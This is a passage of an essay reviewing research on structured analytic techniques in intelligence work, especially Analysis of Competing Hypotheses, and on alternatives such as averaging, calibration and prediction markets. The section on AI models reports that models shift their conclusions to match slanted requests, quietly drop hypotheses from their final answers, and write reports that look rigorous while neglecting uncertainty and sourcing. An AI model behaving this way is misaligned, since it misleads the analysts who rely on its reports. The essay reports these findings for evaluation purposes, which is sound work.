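In the 2018 trial, each analyst worked on the problem once. Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020), in *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, had people playing the part of analysts judge the probabilities of three hypotheses, then apply ACH and judge them again. Comparing each person's judgements before and after makes it easier to see what ACH changes. This design also needs a control group, since people might change their answers simply because they have looked at the problem twice.

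After using ACH, participants' probabilities were less coherent than before and not significantly more accurate than the control group's. The researchers also tested a technique based on Bayes' theorem, which didn't improve accuracy either. So a sounder formula doesn't guarantee more accurate judgements, at least when people have to supply the inputs themselves.

The experiment also tested how people use redundant evidence. Two of the clues were perfectly correlated, so the second added no information to the first.

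Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, report that ACH users in that experiment tended to rate the two clues as if they were independent. This tendency was stronger when the researchers made the repetition more obvious. People who notice that two rows contain the same pattern probably copy the ratings from one to the other, so the table counts the same evidence twice. This is the same mistake as counting the defector's report on the chemical works four times. The experiment suggests that pointing out the overlap is not enough to prevent it, so analysts need an instruction to merge such rows.

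### Evidence of uncertain quality

Real analysts seldom get exact percentages from a truthful source, so Karvetski and Mandel built a more realistic problem and gave it to 227 Canadian graduates online, about half of whom used ACH. Participants had to decide whether people suspected of painting graffiti were gang members or street artists. In each of six cases, they received a background check that rated one answer "likely" or "highly likely", and a claim from each of two informants. Each claim came with a NATO-style code for the informant's reliability and the claim's credibility. A1 means that the source is completely reliable and the claim completely credible, while F3 means that nobody can judge the source's reliability and the claim is possibly true.

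The researchers had no correct answers to compare judgements with in these cases, so they first asked participants what probability they attached to each phrase and code, then used Bayes' theorem to work out what each person should conclude from their own numbers. For example, someone might read "likely" as 75%, trust an A1 informant 95% of the time and an F3 informant 55% of the time. The background check and the F3 informant indicate that the suspect is a street artist, while the A1 informant says he is a gang member. The odds in favour of a street artist start at 3 to 1 from the background check, rise to about 3.7 to 1 after the F3 report, and fall to about 0.19 to 1 after the A1 report. This person should put the probability that the suspect is a gang member at 84%.

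ACH made no significant difference to how close people came to such answers. On average across the two groups, participants agreed with their own Bayesian answer about which hypothesis was likelier in 65% of cases, and their probabilities were about 31 percentage points away from it. The two probabilities for a case added up to between 113% and 121% on average, depending on the strength of the evidence. When participants then had to choose one hypothesis, their choice was consistent with the probabilities they had just given only 74% of the time, counting either choice as consistent after a tie. ACH didn't significantly change the totals or this consistency either. With more than 100 people in each group, the experiment had a good chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.4, so it is better evidence against a moderate benefit than the trial with 50 analysts.

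The six cases formed three pairs. Within each pair, the evidence was equally strong but pointed in opposite directions, so a consistent person would swap the two probabilities. ACH users' answers differed by an average of 22 points within a pair, and the control group's by 18. The difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance (p = .051).

ACH users also gave weight to worthless evidence. If a person thinks an informant has a 50% chance of being right, the informant's claim shouldn't count for either hypothesis. But in the ACH tables, such a claim had about 30% of the effect of one the person considered certain to be true. Three useless informants could therefore roughly cancel out an excellent one. The control group didn't rate the evidence item by item, so nobody knows whether they made the same mistake.

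The experiment's benchmark is imperfect. Almost a third of participants gave at least one phrase or code a probability of 0 or 100%, which the researchers had to adjust slightly to make the calculation work. Participants may also have interpreted "likely" differently when they read it in a case. These problems probably account for some of the 31-point gap. But both groups assigned their probabilities before they learned which method they would use, so the problems can't easily explain why ACH failed to help.

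### How a correction can add error

In 2018, Welton Chang, Elissabeth Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock gave two reasons why structured techniques might not improve accuracy even when they do what their designers intended.

Many biases have an opposite. People can be overconfident or underconfident, and can change their minds too slowly or too fast. The designers of a technique usually worry about only one direction. If an agency teaches analysts to doubt themselves but never measures their confidence, it can't tell when they doubt themselves too much.

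ACH could make underconfident analysts even less confident, since Heuer counted it as an advantage that the method tends to lower analysts' confidence. An earlier study of Canadian strategic intelligence found that analysts' forecasts were, if anything, underconfident. In the graffiti experiment, participants' own readings of the evidence implied probabilities that were on average 33 points away from 50%, but the probabilities they gave were only 13 points away after rescaling.

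The other reason is that each extra step gives analysts' judgements another chance to vary. Chang and his colleagues pointed out that nobody had tested agencies' usual assumption that unaided judgement is erratic and that a procedure will make it steadier. They suspected that dividing a judgement into dozens of small ratings makes it less reliable, because analysts have to interpret vague terms such as "inconsistent" again in every cell.

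The size of this effect matters because random error can outweigh a bias. The average squared error of a group's judgements equals the square of their shared bias plus the square of their spread around their own average. Suppose the right probability is 60%, and analysts without a technique average 70% with a spread of 5 points. Their average squared error is 0.10² + 0.05², or 0.0125. If a technique removes the bias but increases the spread to 15 points, the error rises to 0.15², or 0.0225, and the typical analyst is further from the truth than before.

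The ACH scale can easily produce such a spread, even among analysts who read the evidence the same way. For example, three analysts might agree that five items count weakly against hypothesis A and three items count more strongly against hypothesis B. All three give A a total of −5. The first analyst uses −2 freely, gives B −6 and ranks A first. The second saves −2 for extreme cases, gives B −3 and ranks B first. The third uses −2 for two of the three items against B and gets a tie.

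The experiments offer limited support for this argument. The inconsistent ratings in the British trial and the 22-point differences in the graffiti experiment both suggest that ACH adds noise, though the effect in the graffiti experiment was small. ACH also seems to have pushed people in the same wrong direction. When Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin averaged several people's answers, the averages were more accurate before ACH than after it, and the gap widened as they averaged more people. Averaging cancels out random errors, so the gap should have narrowed if noise were the only problem.

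### Whether artificial problems are a fair test

Supporters of ACH can object that these experiments don't test the method on the problems it was designed for. Participants were given the hypotheses, so they couldn't benefit from the advice to think of more. They had between 3 and 12 short items to consider, whereas an analyst might have to keep track of hundreds of reports. Heuer also hoped ACH would help people deal with deception, which the truth serum ruled out.

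Dhami and colleagues reply that ACH should be easier to apply to simple problems than to messy ones, and that they see no reason why it should help with messy problems when it fails on simple ones. This is only partly convincing, because a table could help analysts who have so much evidence that they would otherwise forget much of it, even if it is little use to those with only a few items. There is a hint of this in the British trial, where 23 of the 25 ACH users considered all 12 characteristics, compared with 17 of the control group.

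The reply is stronger on combining the evidence. The scoring rule leaves out base rates and supporting evidence whether a case has 12 items or 300, and a longer table gives analysts more chances to rate items inconsistently. More realistic problems would also contain more overlapping reports.

Two features of the tribe problem make it a weaker test than it seems. The correct answer depends on treating the characteristics as independent, but an analyst might reasonably suspect that, for instance, religious people are more likely to wear traditional clothes. The instructions gave no information on this, and the researchers found no sign in the notes that anyone had considered it. The analysts were also so inaccurate that their answers contained little information about which tribe was more likely, and a method that helps slightly is hard to detect when nearly everyone is close to guessing.

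Some researchers have tried loosening the ACH procedure. In 2020 Jennifer Stromer-Galley and her colleagues compared flexible with more structured support for analysts' reasoning, and favoured the flexible approach. Their technique had no table and let people use supporting evidence when ranking the hypotheses. The technique dropped two of ACH's most distinctive features, so the result can't be counted as a success for ACH. The study also doesn't settle the question of accuracy, because it examined the quality of people's reasoning, and a well-argued report can still reach the wrong conclusion.

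### Two reviews that disagree

Stephen Coulthart reviewed the research on 12 core techniques in his dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, and in a 2017 article. From a random sample of more than 2,000 studies, he concluded that there was moderate to strong evidence for three techniques: ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy. By contrast, in *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024), John Wilcox and Mandel judged that ACH as a whole does little or nothing to improve the quality of judgements and may harm it, although some parts of it might help. They based this on seven articles describing six experiments, and advised agencies not to require analysts to train in ACH or use it.

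Timing explains much of the disagreement. Of the six experiments in the later review, only the one on the USS Iowa explosion had appeared when Coulthart wrote. The other five are Whitesmith's test based on the Iraq intelligence, the study of law students by Maegherman and colleagues, and the three experiments on probabilities described above. Coulthart therefore wrote before the first careful measurements of accuracy, which were disappointing.

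The reviewers also judged the evidence by different standards. Coulthart drew on a wide range of research to judge whether a technique is effective, and at that time almost every study of ACH had measured confirmation bias or some outcome other than accuracy. Even by that standard, his verdict on ACH was generous, because the Iowa experiment found less bias only among beginners, and most of the other studies were tiny or had no suitable control group.

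Coulthart's detailed findings are less favourable to ACH than his overall rating. He found that weighing evidence appears to matter more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis, and his experiment with 21 graduate students gave the same result. These findings support comparing and weighing items, which many other methods also involve, but count against ACH's distinctive rule of looking for evidence against a hypothesis. In the British trial, too, comparing items was the only part that clearly worked.

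The later review has the better evidence, but its six experiments are not fully independent. Mandel and Karvetski worked on all three that asked for probabilities and compared them with a Bayesian answer. Mandel also co-wrote the review and the 2018 critique by Chang and his colleagues. Researchers who expect a method to fail may unintentionally choose problems that expose its weaknesses, and a problem with very unequal base rates exposes a weakness of ACH. But Mandel and Karvetski randomly assigned people to groups, reported the large benefit for rating evidence, and made the data from the graffiti experiment public. The three experiments by other teams also found no clear overall benefit, though they looked mainly at bias.

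Kristan Wheaton, who was not part of this group, compared several levels of training and support in ACH in 2014. He had earlier proposed an improved version of the method, so he had no obvious reason to want it to fail. The people who didn't use ACH at all were the most accurate. But his report was not peer-reviewed and gave too little detail for anyone to interpret the result with confidence.

The most useful next step would be for a team that hasn't argued for or against ACH to repeat the British trial with more analysts, a long and disorderly file of evidence, and base rates that don't determine the answer. No such trial seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. Some researchers have started applying the method with AI systems instead. *Before the Action* (2026) tests how well language models generate hypotheses about events that haven't happened yet. It includes written instructions for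 ACH, an assumptions check and several other techniques, as well as a baseline in which the model generates its hypotheses in a single pass. The baseline allows a direct comparison between ACH and no ACH, but the evaluators compare sets of hypotheses, so the test can't show whether the ratings in the ACH table lead to accurate probabilities.

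## Methods with better evidence of improving judgement

In the 2018 trial, a half-day course in ACH did not improve the British analysts' probability estimates. Their agency could have spent the time on other methods, several of which researchers have tested against correct answers or real events.

### Correcting and averaging probabilities

The easiest method is to adjust an analyst's probabilities after she has finished, so that they are consistent with each other. Suppose she gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 to four hypotheses, exactly one of which must be true. These add up to 1.2 instead of 1. A colleague can subtract 0.05 from each to get 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.25, the closest set of numbers that adds up to 1. The colleague can also divide each number by 1.2, which gives about 0.17, 0.25, 0.33 and 0.25.

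When the trial's researchers applied the first correction to the 50 analysts' answers about the captured man's tribe, the average error fell by 35%, from 0.23 to 0.15. Correcting by division instead would have cut it to 0.13, but one problem isn't enough to establish which correction is better in general.

The cut in error came from correcting a mistake in the analysts' arithmetic, which added no knowledge. It made them only about as accurate as someone who gives each tribe a 25% probability without reading anything.

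The correction also requires a complete list of hypotheses. If the true hypothesis may be missing from the list, forcing the probabilities to total 100% makes the listed ones look too likely. Analysts can guard against this by adding "none of these" to the list and giving it a probability.

The next step is aggregation, which in its simplest form means averaging several people's separate judgements. One analyst's overestimate partly cancels another's underestimate. If their errors are independent, averaging three people's judgements reduces the random squared error to a third of one person's, but any error they all share remains. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts gave an error of 0.09, 61% below the original figure.

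But when the researchers ran the calculation on random numbers, averaging reduced the error by a similar proportion, because the average of many random answers approaches 25% for each tribe, which is a fairly good answer to this problem. Much of the gain from averaging therefore came from pulling extreme answers towards the middle. Even the average of all 50 analysts' answers was barely more accurate than copying the tribes' population shares, which gives an error of 0.10.

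The analysts' averages did contain some knowledge. The ranking of the four tribes became more accurate as the researchers averaged more people's estimates, but it did not improve when they averaged more of the random numbers.

An agency can get most of the benefit with far fewer than 50 analysts. Adding a second analyst significantly raised the chance of a smaller error, as did adding a third, but no single addition after that did. Three colleagues who have already read the same file can each write down a probability in a few minutes, provided they do so before discussing it.

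More complicated averages may not be worth the extra effort. The researchers tried giving more weight to analysts whose original probabilities came closer to adding up to 1, so that someone who gave every tribe 50% counted for only about 8% as much as a perfectly coherent colleague. This weighting worked slightly worse than a plain average. It had worked better in an earlier study with general-knowledge questions, perhaps because the people with coherent answers also knew more facts.

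### Training in probability

The largest test of training came from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, launched in 2011. Five university teams competed to predict world political and economic events. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree and ran experiments on them. Mellers, Stone and colleagues report on the tournament's first two years in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), when 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events.

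In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned forecasters to a short course in probability, a course in writing scenarios, or no training. In the probability course, they taught forecasters to start with a comparison class, a set of similar past cases. To estimate the chance that an African president will lose power this year, a forecaster would first find out how often such leaders lose power in a year, then adjust for what is unusual about this one. The course also covered extrapolating trends, averaging several estimates and using statistical models where they exist, and included warnings about wishful thinking, confirmation bias and hindsight.

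*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that people who took a forecasting course lasting less than an hour had Brier scores 6 to 11% better than the control group's over four years. A score of 0.20, for example, would improve to about 0.18 to 0.19. Practice also helped, largely independently of the training.

This gain is modest, but the evidence for it is much stronger than any evidence for ACH. The researchers assigned people at random, scored them on real events that nobody could look up in advance, and found the benefit year after year. However, the forecasters were volunteers who knew they would be scored, and analysts who don't expect to be scored may apply less of the course. Chang and colleagues also couldn't tell which parts of the course were responsible, so an agency that shortens it may cut the part that works.

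The project also randomly assigned some forecasters to teams of about 15, who shared news articles and argued about the evidence on a website. Team members were more accurate than people who worked alone. Earlier experiments had given less encouraging results for groups, but these teams had clear standards for criticising their own reasoning and got regular scores.

A second, narrower kind of training teaches people how to combine a base rate with new evidence. Suppose 1% of 40-year-old women who attend routine screening have breast cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers but also gives a positive result to 9.6% of women without cancer. In one study, 95 out of 100 doctors overestimated the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer, typically by a factor of about ten.

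The answer is easier to find with whole numbers of people. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of them test positive. Of the 990 who don't have it, about 95 test positive. So 8 of the about 103 women who test positive have cancer, or just under 8%.

Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, taught 43 analysts to draw probability problems as branching diagrams. Immediately afterwards, their probabilities were closer to adding up to 100% and to the answers from Bayes' theorem. They were also more likely to always choose the category they had rated more probable, which people in the graffiti experiment had often failed to do, with or without ACH.

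Mandel tested the same analysts before and after the lesson and had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. It is also unclear how long the improvement lasted. But in earlier experiments by Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer, people who learned with diagrams of this kind did as well after five weeks or three months as they had straight after the lesson, while people who learned the formula forgot much of it. The method also needs numbers to put into the diagram, and analysts often have to guess them.

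### Games that teach people about bias

IARPA also paid for computer games designed to reduce bias. In 2015 Carey Morewedge and his colleagues published two experiments with them. In the first game, the player searches for a missing neighbour and makes judgements that are prone to confirmation bias and two other biases. After each level, the player learns what the biases are, sees how badly they affected his or her choices, and practises avoiding them. Other participants watched a half-hour video about the same biases.

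The games reduced players' bias by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% two months or more later, compared with their scores before training. The videos reduced bias by about 19% at both points. The improvement extended to kinds of problem the training hadn't covered. Few other methods have reduced confirmation bias for so long after a single session, and Heuer had doubted that teaching people about their biases would help at all. The games may work when warnings don't because players see themselves make the mistake.

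These tests measured bias with questionnaires, so they don't show that players would judge real cases more accurately. In 2019 Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge came closer to showing this by giving the training to 290 graduate students in three professional programmes. Some students happened to be scheduled to train before a business exercise, and others after it. The exercise was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, and the students didn't know it was connected to the game. Those who had already trained were less likely to choose the solution that confirmed the obvious but wrong hypothesis.

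That study measured a single decision by students, and timetables rather than random assignment determined who trained first. In 2021, Hans Korteling and two colleagues reviewed research on training against bias and found only a dozen adequate studies with a delayed test. Only one of these tested whether the benefits carried over to a different setting. For reducing confirmation bias, the evidence is still better for a training game than for ACH, but there is little evidence from working analysts for either.

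### Scoring forecasts, and which way the bias runs

An agency that records its analysts' probabilities and later checks what happened can adjust later forecasts for habitual caution or overconfidence, which is called recalibration. For example, if events to which a team gives 70% happen about 84% of the time, the agency could square the odds of the team's forecasts. This changes a forecast of 70% (odds of 7 to 3) to 84% (49 to 9), and a forecast of 30% to 16%.

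In 2014 Mandel and Alan Barnes checked 1,514 forecasts from the Middle East division of Canada's Intelligence Secretariat. The analysts were good at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't, but gave probabilities too close to 50%, especially on the subjects that mattered most to policymakers. Moving the probabilities further from 50% removed much of this underconfidence.

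Research on other officials suggests the opposite. Jeffrey Friedman, in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), analysed more than 60,000 judgements by 1,894 military and civilian officials from over 40 countries, most of them students at defence colleges. He asked them, for example, how likely it was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% to everything.

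The two sets of results differ in several ways, and Friedman's data count against some of the possible explanations. The officials he studied were just as overconfident when they used words such as "almost certain" as when they used numbers, and even more overconfident when they predicted future events, so the format of the questions is probably not the reason. The large share of military officers is probably not the reason either, since the civilians did no better.

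The most plausible explanation is how people reached the judgements. Friedman measured quick intuitions on a wide range of subjects, whereas the Canadian analysts wrote about their own region in reports that colleagues and managers reviewed. The analysts could also leave out questions they knew little about. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, worry that analysts who must answer for their judgements and keep hearing warnings about overconfidence will become too cautious.

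But careful review doesn't guarantee caution. Friedman cites a study by Nicholas Miller of 199 judgements about nuclear proliferation in American National Intelligence Estimates, which also go through extensive review. The early judgements were quite overconfident, and later ones were better. So an agency has to measure its own analysts' calibration before it knows whether to correct for overconfidence or underconfidence.

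If Friedman's officials had said 70% instead of 90%, their Brier score on those statements would have improved from 0.35 to 0.26. But if underconfident analysts who say 80% about events that happen 90% of the time also lowered their estimates to 70%, their score would worsen from 0.10 to 0.13.

Friedman also tested brief feedback. Before the survey, 689 randomly chosen officials spent about two minutes on a graph showing how overconfident earlier participants had been. Their average score was 0.274, better than the 0.291 of the 643 who did not see the graph. That is a good improvement for two minutes' work, but the group with feedback still did worse than someone who always answered 50%. About nine-tenths of the gain came from the officials becoming less certain of everything, which is the blanket shift that Mandel and Tetlock worry about. It helped here because nearly everyone was overconfident.

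In another experiment, Friedman asked half of a group how likely it was that the terrorist group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half how likely the reverse was. Across 280 such questions, the two halves' average answers added up to 110%. People apparently find it easier to think of reasons why a statement might be true than why it might be false. A manager who asks only "How likely is it that these tubes are for centrifuges?" may therefore get too high an answer, and should also ask how likely it is that they are for rockets.

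### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed amount if an event happens. A contract that pays 100 points and sells for 70 implies a probability of about 70%. Traders can profit by correcting a wrong price, so the market combines many people's judgements and rewards the accurate ones. American intelligence analysts have had such a market on a classified network.

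In 2018 Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner compared this market with ordinary intelligence reports on 99 questions. The reports seldom gave numerical probabilities, so five analysts who hadn't worked on them read each report and estimated the probability it implied. On average, the market's probabilities were about 11 percentage points closer to what happened than the analysts' estimates.

Each reader also gave a personal forecast before reading the report and another at the end. Mandel used these forecasts to reanalyse the data in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is ...* (2019):

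| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Reader's own forecast before reading the report | 0.194 |
| Reader's estimate of what the report implied | 0.252 |
| The same estimate, updated for later events | 0.238 |
| Reader's own final forecast | 0.150 |

Individual readers were about as accurate as the market before they read the report and slightly more accurate at the end, although the final difference could be due to chance. This counts against the idea that the market won because it combined many people's judgements. Mandel also doubts that the readers' estimates measured the reports at all. The estimates correlated at 0.52 with the readers' earlier forecasts, so they may partly reflect the readers' own opinions, along with some confusion.

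Even if the market was more accurate, its traders had other advantages. They chose which questions to answer and when to update, got clear feedback, and had volunteered, presumably because they liked forecasting. People who write reports usually have an assigned subject and a deadline. Mandel concludes that the study neither confirms nor rules out a benefit from the market, and recommends giving the same questions to conventional teams and to the market.

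In his reanalysis, readers' own forecasts improved a good deal after they had read the report and considered newer information. If the reports contributed to this, their authors knew something valuable that readers couldn't turn back into a probability. Authors could easily fix that by stating the probability as a number.

### Questions that get a definite answer

Some of these methods work only on questions that somebody can later settle. A useful check is what Tetlock calls the clairvoyance test, which a question passes if someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it means. "Will relations between the two countries get worse?" fails, but "Will either country recall its ambassador by 1 June?" passes. Even in Stastny and Lehner's study, 28 of the 99 questions failed.

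| Method | Main cost | Does it need questions with a later, definite answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Making probabilities add up | A few minutes | No |
| Averaging separate judgements | Time from two or more extra people | No |
| Course in probability | Under an hour | Only to check whether it worked |
| Debiasing game or video | Half an hour or more | No |
| Recalibration | Years of records | Yes |
| Feedback on calibration | Minutes, once someone has the scores | Yes, but known facts can stand in for forecasts |
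| Prediction market | Continuing time from many traders | Yes |

An agency that mostly studies questions with no clear answer can still use the methods marked "No". It can also test its analysts' calibration with factual questions, as Friedman did, and get results the same day. But analysts who are overconfident on a quiz about world affairs may be underconfident about their own subject, so the agency shouldn't use quiz results to adjust specialist forecasts.

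In *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, RAND researchers Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) propose using forecasting to supplement, but not replace, scenario planning, red teams and the other structured techniques that analysts already use. The paper does not test this proposal, which would leave the weaknesses of those techniques in place. For instance, if writing scenarios makes every outcome seem likelier, assigning a probability to each scenario won't correct that.

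Combining ACH with scored forecasts could still produce the evidence that agencies lack. In the last step of ACH, analysts list future observations that would change their judgement. They could estimate the probability of each one occurring by a set date and score the estimates later. If an agency randomly assigned half its teams to use ACH and asked all its teams the same forecasting questions, it would find out within a year or two whether the technique helps on real work.

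### AI models that use the techniques

Agencies could also have AI models carry out the techniques, which takes almost no staff time. The results so far look much like those for people. *Before the Action* tested 15 models by having them suggest hypotheses for 988 cases from research papers, company accounts, computer failures and accident investigations, with the conclusions removed. Each model answered once without the techniques and once with a choice of 12. Another AI model then compared the answers in pairs, and its rankings closely matched those of human experts.

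Nine models received higher ratings with the techniques and six received lower ones, with an average change of roughly zero. Kimi K2.5, the weakest model, gained the most, going from winning 12% of its comparisons to 21%. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest, lost the most, falling from 72% to 57%. But a model's initial strength barely predicted whether the techniques would help it.

The researchers noticed one way the techniques did harm. Some models produced many good hypotheses in the intermediate steps and then dropped most of them from the final answer. A person who checks only the final answer would not learn that the model had considered them. Since models chose their own techniques, the test can't show whether ACH in particular was useful.

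Accuracy is easier to judge when models forecast events. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 100 questions about events in late 2024, using a plain prompt and 37 variations on it. Brier scores were mostly between 0.21 and 0.23.

| Added instruction | Change in Brier score (negative is better) |
|---|---|
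| Start from the base rate | −0.011 |
| Carry out a premortem | −0.008 |
| Beware of overconfidence | 0.000 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |
| Propose several answers, evaluate them and select one | +0.033 |

Only the last two differences were statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of instructions they tested, and both made the forecasts worse. The models that reasoned in a Bayesian way also gave more extreme probabilities, on average 20 percentage points from 50% instead of 13, so they may have become overconfident. The four models date from 2024 and current ones are far more capable, so the effect sizes are probably out of date. The test's design is still a good one for an agency to copy, because it compares each instruction with a plain request and scores both against what happened.

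*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested 14 models on data with a known correct answer. The models that were most often right when the request was neutral were often also the most likely to change their conclusions when it was slanted towards one answer. An analyst who hopes for a particular answer may therefore get it even from an excellent model. Asking the same question with the opposite slant and comparing the two answers would reveal this with little effort.

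A model can also write a report that looks well reasoned without doing the hardest parts. According to the University of New Hampshire's *NSIA Scholarship in Action* (2026), researchers rated reports by Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot against ODNI's analytic standards. Both models did best on clear argument and on discussing alternatives, which are the most visible products of a structured technique. They were worse at describing the quality of sources, expressing uncertainty, and separating facts from assumptions.

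## How the techniques are used in practice

Agencies have spent a lot on teaching structured techniques, but many analysts don't use them. For *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, Coulthart surveyed 80 analysts at one American intelligence agency and interviewed 15 of them afterwards. One in three said they never used the techniques.

Analysts were more likely to use structured analytic techniques if they had been trained or thought the techniques valuable. Coulthart measured both relations with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect one). It was 0.41 for training and 0.23 for perceived value, though the second figure was barely statistically significant (p = .049). Training may lead analysts to use the techniques, but analysts who already like them may also be more likely to seek training.

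Time pressure on analysts made no detectable difference (p = .74). This is surprising given what Artner and colleagues heard in 2014, when they interviewed managers and specialists in analytic methods at several agencies and held a discussion with a group of analysts. Almost everyone said that many analysts find the techniques too slow, especially for short reports with tight deadlines. Advocates replied that using a technique early in a project saves time later, when colleagues edit the paper and other offices have to agree to it.

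Both findings could be right. If nearly everyone at an agency is in a hurry, the busiest analysts won't differ much from the rest, even though lack of time limits all of them. Analysts who call a technique "too slow" may also mean that it isn't worth the time, which would fit Coulthart's finding about perceived value. And a survey of 80 people has only about an even chance of detecting a correlation as weak as 0.23, so time pressure could still matter a little. Giving sceptical analysts an extra day may not lead them to use ACH.

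Training doesn't guarantee use either. Eleven people who had worked as analysts at the European Union's intelligence centre answered a questionnaire. Most had some training in the techniques, but the centre's analysts seldom used them. Similarly, the law students who learned about ACH mostly didn't use its table. After a small survey at an American fusion centre, an office where different levels of government share information about threats, Coulthart wrote that most analysts consider the techniques useful, "just not for them".

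Use of structured techniques may be falling in some fields. The SANS Institute's *SANS 2024 CTI Survey* (2024) covered 811 people who analyse threats to computer networks. Of these, 22% used the techniques frequently, down from 31% in the previous year's survey. Part of the drop may be due to differences in who answered each year.

### What RAND found in finished papers

Artner and colleagues also read 63 finished intelligence papers and looked for signs that the authors had used a technique. Some of the papers came from the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for all the American agencies.

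| Papers reviewed | Number showing use | Techniques |
|---|---|---|
| 29 CIA assessments, July 2014 | 6 | Scenarios (3), key assumptions check, Team A/Team B, list of warning signs |
| 14 National Intelligence Council products, July 2014 | 4 | Scenarios (2), "What If?" analysis, list of warning signs |
| 20 CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency papers on four issues, 2013 | 8 | Scenarios (5), group brainstorming, list of warning signs, comparison with historical cases |

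In total, 18 of the 63 products, or 29%, mentioned a technique, and two of the four council products did so only in a box or an appendix. The share across all the agencies' work was probably lower, because the reviewers concentrated on longer papers, where they expected to find the techniques. Some authors may have used a technique without mentioning it, but the reviewers thought this unlikely for most of the CIA papers, since almost all of them included a note on their research methods.

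None of the 63 papers visibly used ACH, the technique that researchers have tested most. Ten used scenarios, which made experts' forecasts less accurate in Tetlock's experiments.

In one of the CIA papers, analysts did a thorough key assumptions check. They began with a widely shared judgement (the reviewers don't reveal the subject) and identified four assumptions underneath it. For each assumption, they set out the evidence for and against it, noted what they didn't know, worked out what would follow if it were false, and looked for signs that it had once been true but no longer was. In an appendix, they stated how confident they were in each assumption, recorded dissenting views, and judged how much the conclusion depended on it.

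The reviewers thought the check had helped the authors identify what could change the situation and discuss several plausible outcomes. But they doubted the paper would suit a senior official who wanted a single forecast, and thought it was most useful to specialists working out how to deal with a range of outcomes.

Other papers used their techniques less well. Readers of the Team A/Team B paper couldn't tell whether the two teams really disagreed or were only playing roles, which matters because sincere dissent seems to work better. Most of the 2013 scenario papers didn't explain how the authors arrived at their scenarios. Some listed warning signs that were too general to recognise easily.

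### Why the review can't show that the techniques helped

Papers that used a structured technique generally covered a wider range of outcomes. Most of the others gave the consensus view and assumed that current trends would continue. The reviewers also thought that papers using a technique tended to separate assumptions from judgements more clearly. Both kinds of paper rarely described the reliability of their sources consistently.

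However, the authors chose whether to use a technique, and those who already had several outcomes in mind had more reason to write scenarios. Every paper with a technique also dealt mainly with an open question about the future, while some of the others dealt with facts about the past or present. A set of scenarios has to describe more than one outcome, so the main finding is true almost by definition for ten of the 18 papers. The reviewers also knew whether each paper used a technique when they judged its quality.

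Artner and colleagues didn't check whether any of the papers turned out to be right. That would have required knowing the correct answers, and a simple score would have favoured authors who made easy predictions. They suggested that a later review pick questions on which the agencies eventually got reliable information, such as the properties of a secret weapon that a country later used in battle. Artner said in 2022 that the agencies had not funded a continuation.

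The reviewers presented the work as a pilot to show how a larger study could be done, and it is useful for that purpose. It is also one of the few published descriptions of how analysts use the techniques in real reports, but it is weak evidence that the techniques improve analysis.

### One name, several procedures

Counting the papers that use a technique is informative only if people mean the same thing by its name. *Teaching Structured Analytic Techniques across Nations* (Borg and Gustafson, 2025) compared teaching in several NATO countries and found clear differences between America and Europe, and between agencies. Americans treat the techniques as separate tools, while Europeans put more emphasis on an overall method that includes them. Generations also differ within Europe, since newer analysts learned the techniques from the start and see the value of a method based on social science.

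Two analysts who both say in a survey that they used a key assumptions check may have used it very differently. One might fill in the table, attach it to her report and do nothing more with it. The other might turn his weakest assumption into a new hypothesis, compare it with the others, and ask collectors to look for evidence that would show which is right.

Borg and Gustafson argue that research which overlooks such differences misrepresents how effective the techniques are. That is a fair criticism of any study that records only whether people "used ACH", since even official versions of ACH add up the ratings differently. But defenders of the techniques could use the same argument to dismiss any bad result, by saying that the researchers tested the wrong version. Researchers can prevent this by specifying the steps in advance and recording who followed them.

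Borg and Gustafson favour using the techniques collaboratively and creatively, combined with critical thinking. They base this on the experience of Norwegian intelligence specialists, research inside the British agencies and feedback from Ukrainian officers. According to the Norwegian Defence University College's *The Ukrainians trained in intelligence*, Borg led a course in the techniques for Ukrainian officers in Oslo. People fighting a large war are well placed to judge whether a method is practical, but they can't tell from a course whether it will make their judgements more accurate. Their feedback may also be favourable out of politeness to their instructor.

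### Imitation and ritual

Mandel and Tetlock argued in 2018 that the techniques spread from country to country mainly by imitation. Influential people in the most powerful organisation endorsed them, and no other agency wanted to fall behind what was now considered good practice. Sociologists call this institutional isomorphism: organisations in the same field grow alike whether or not their shared practices work. Allied agencies also have to work together, which gives them a reason to adopt each other's methods even when others would work better.

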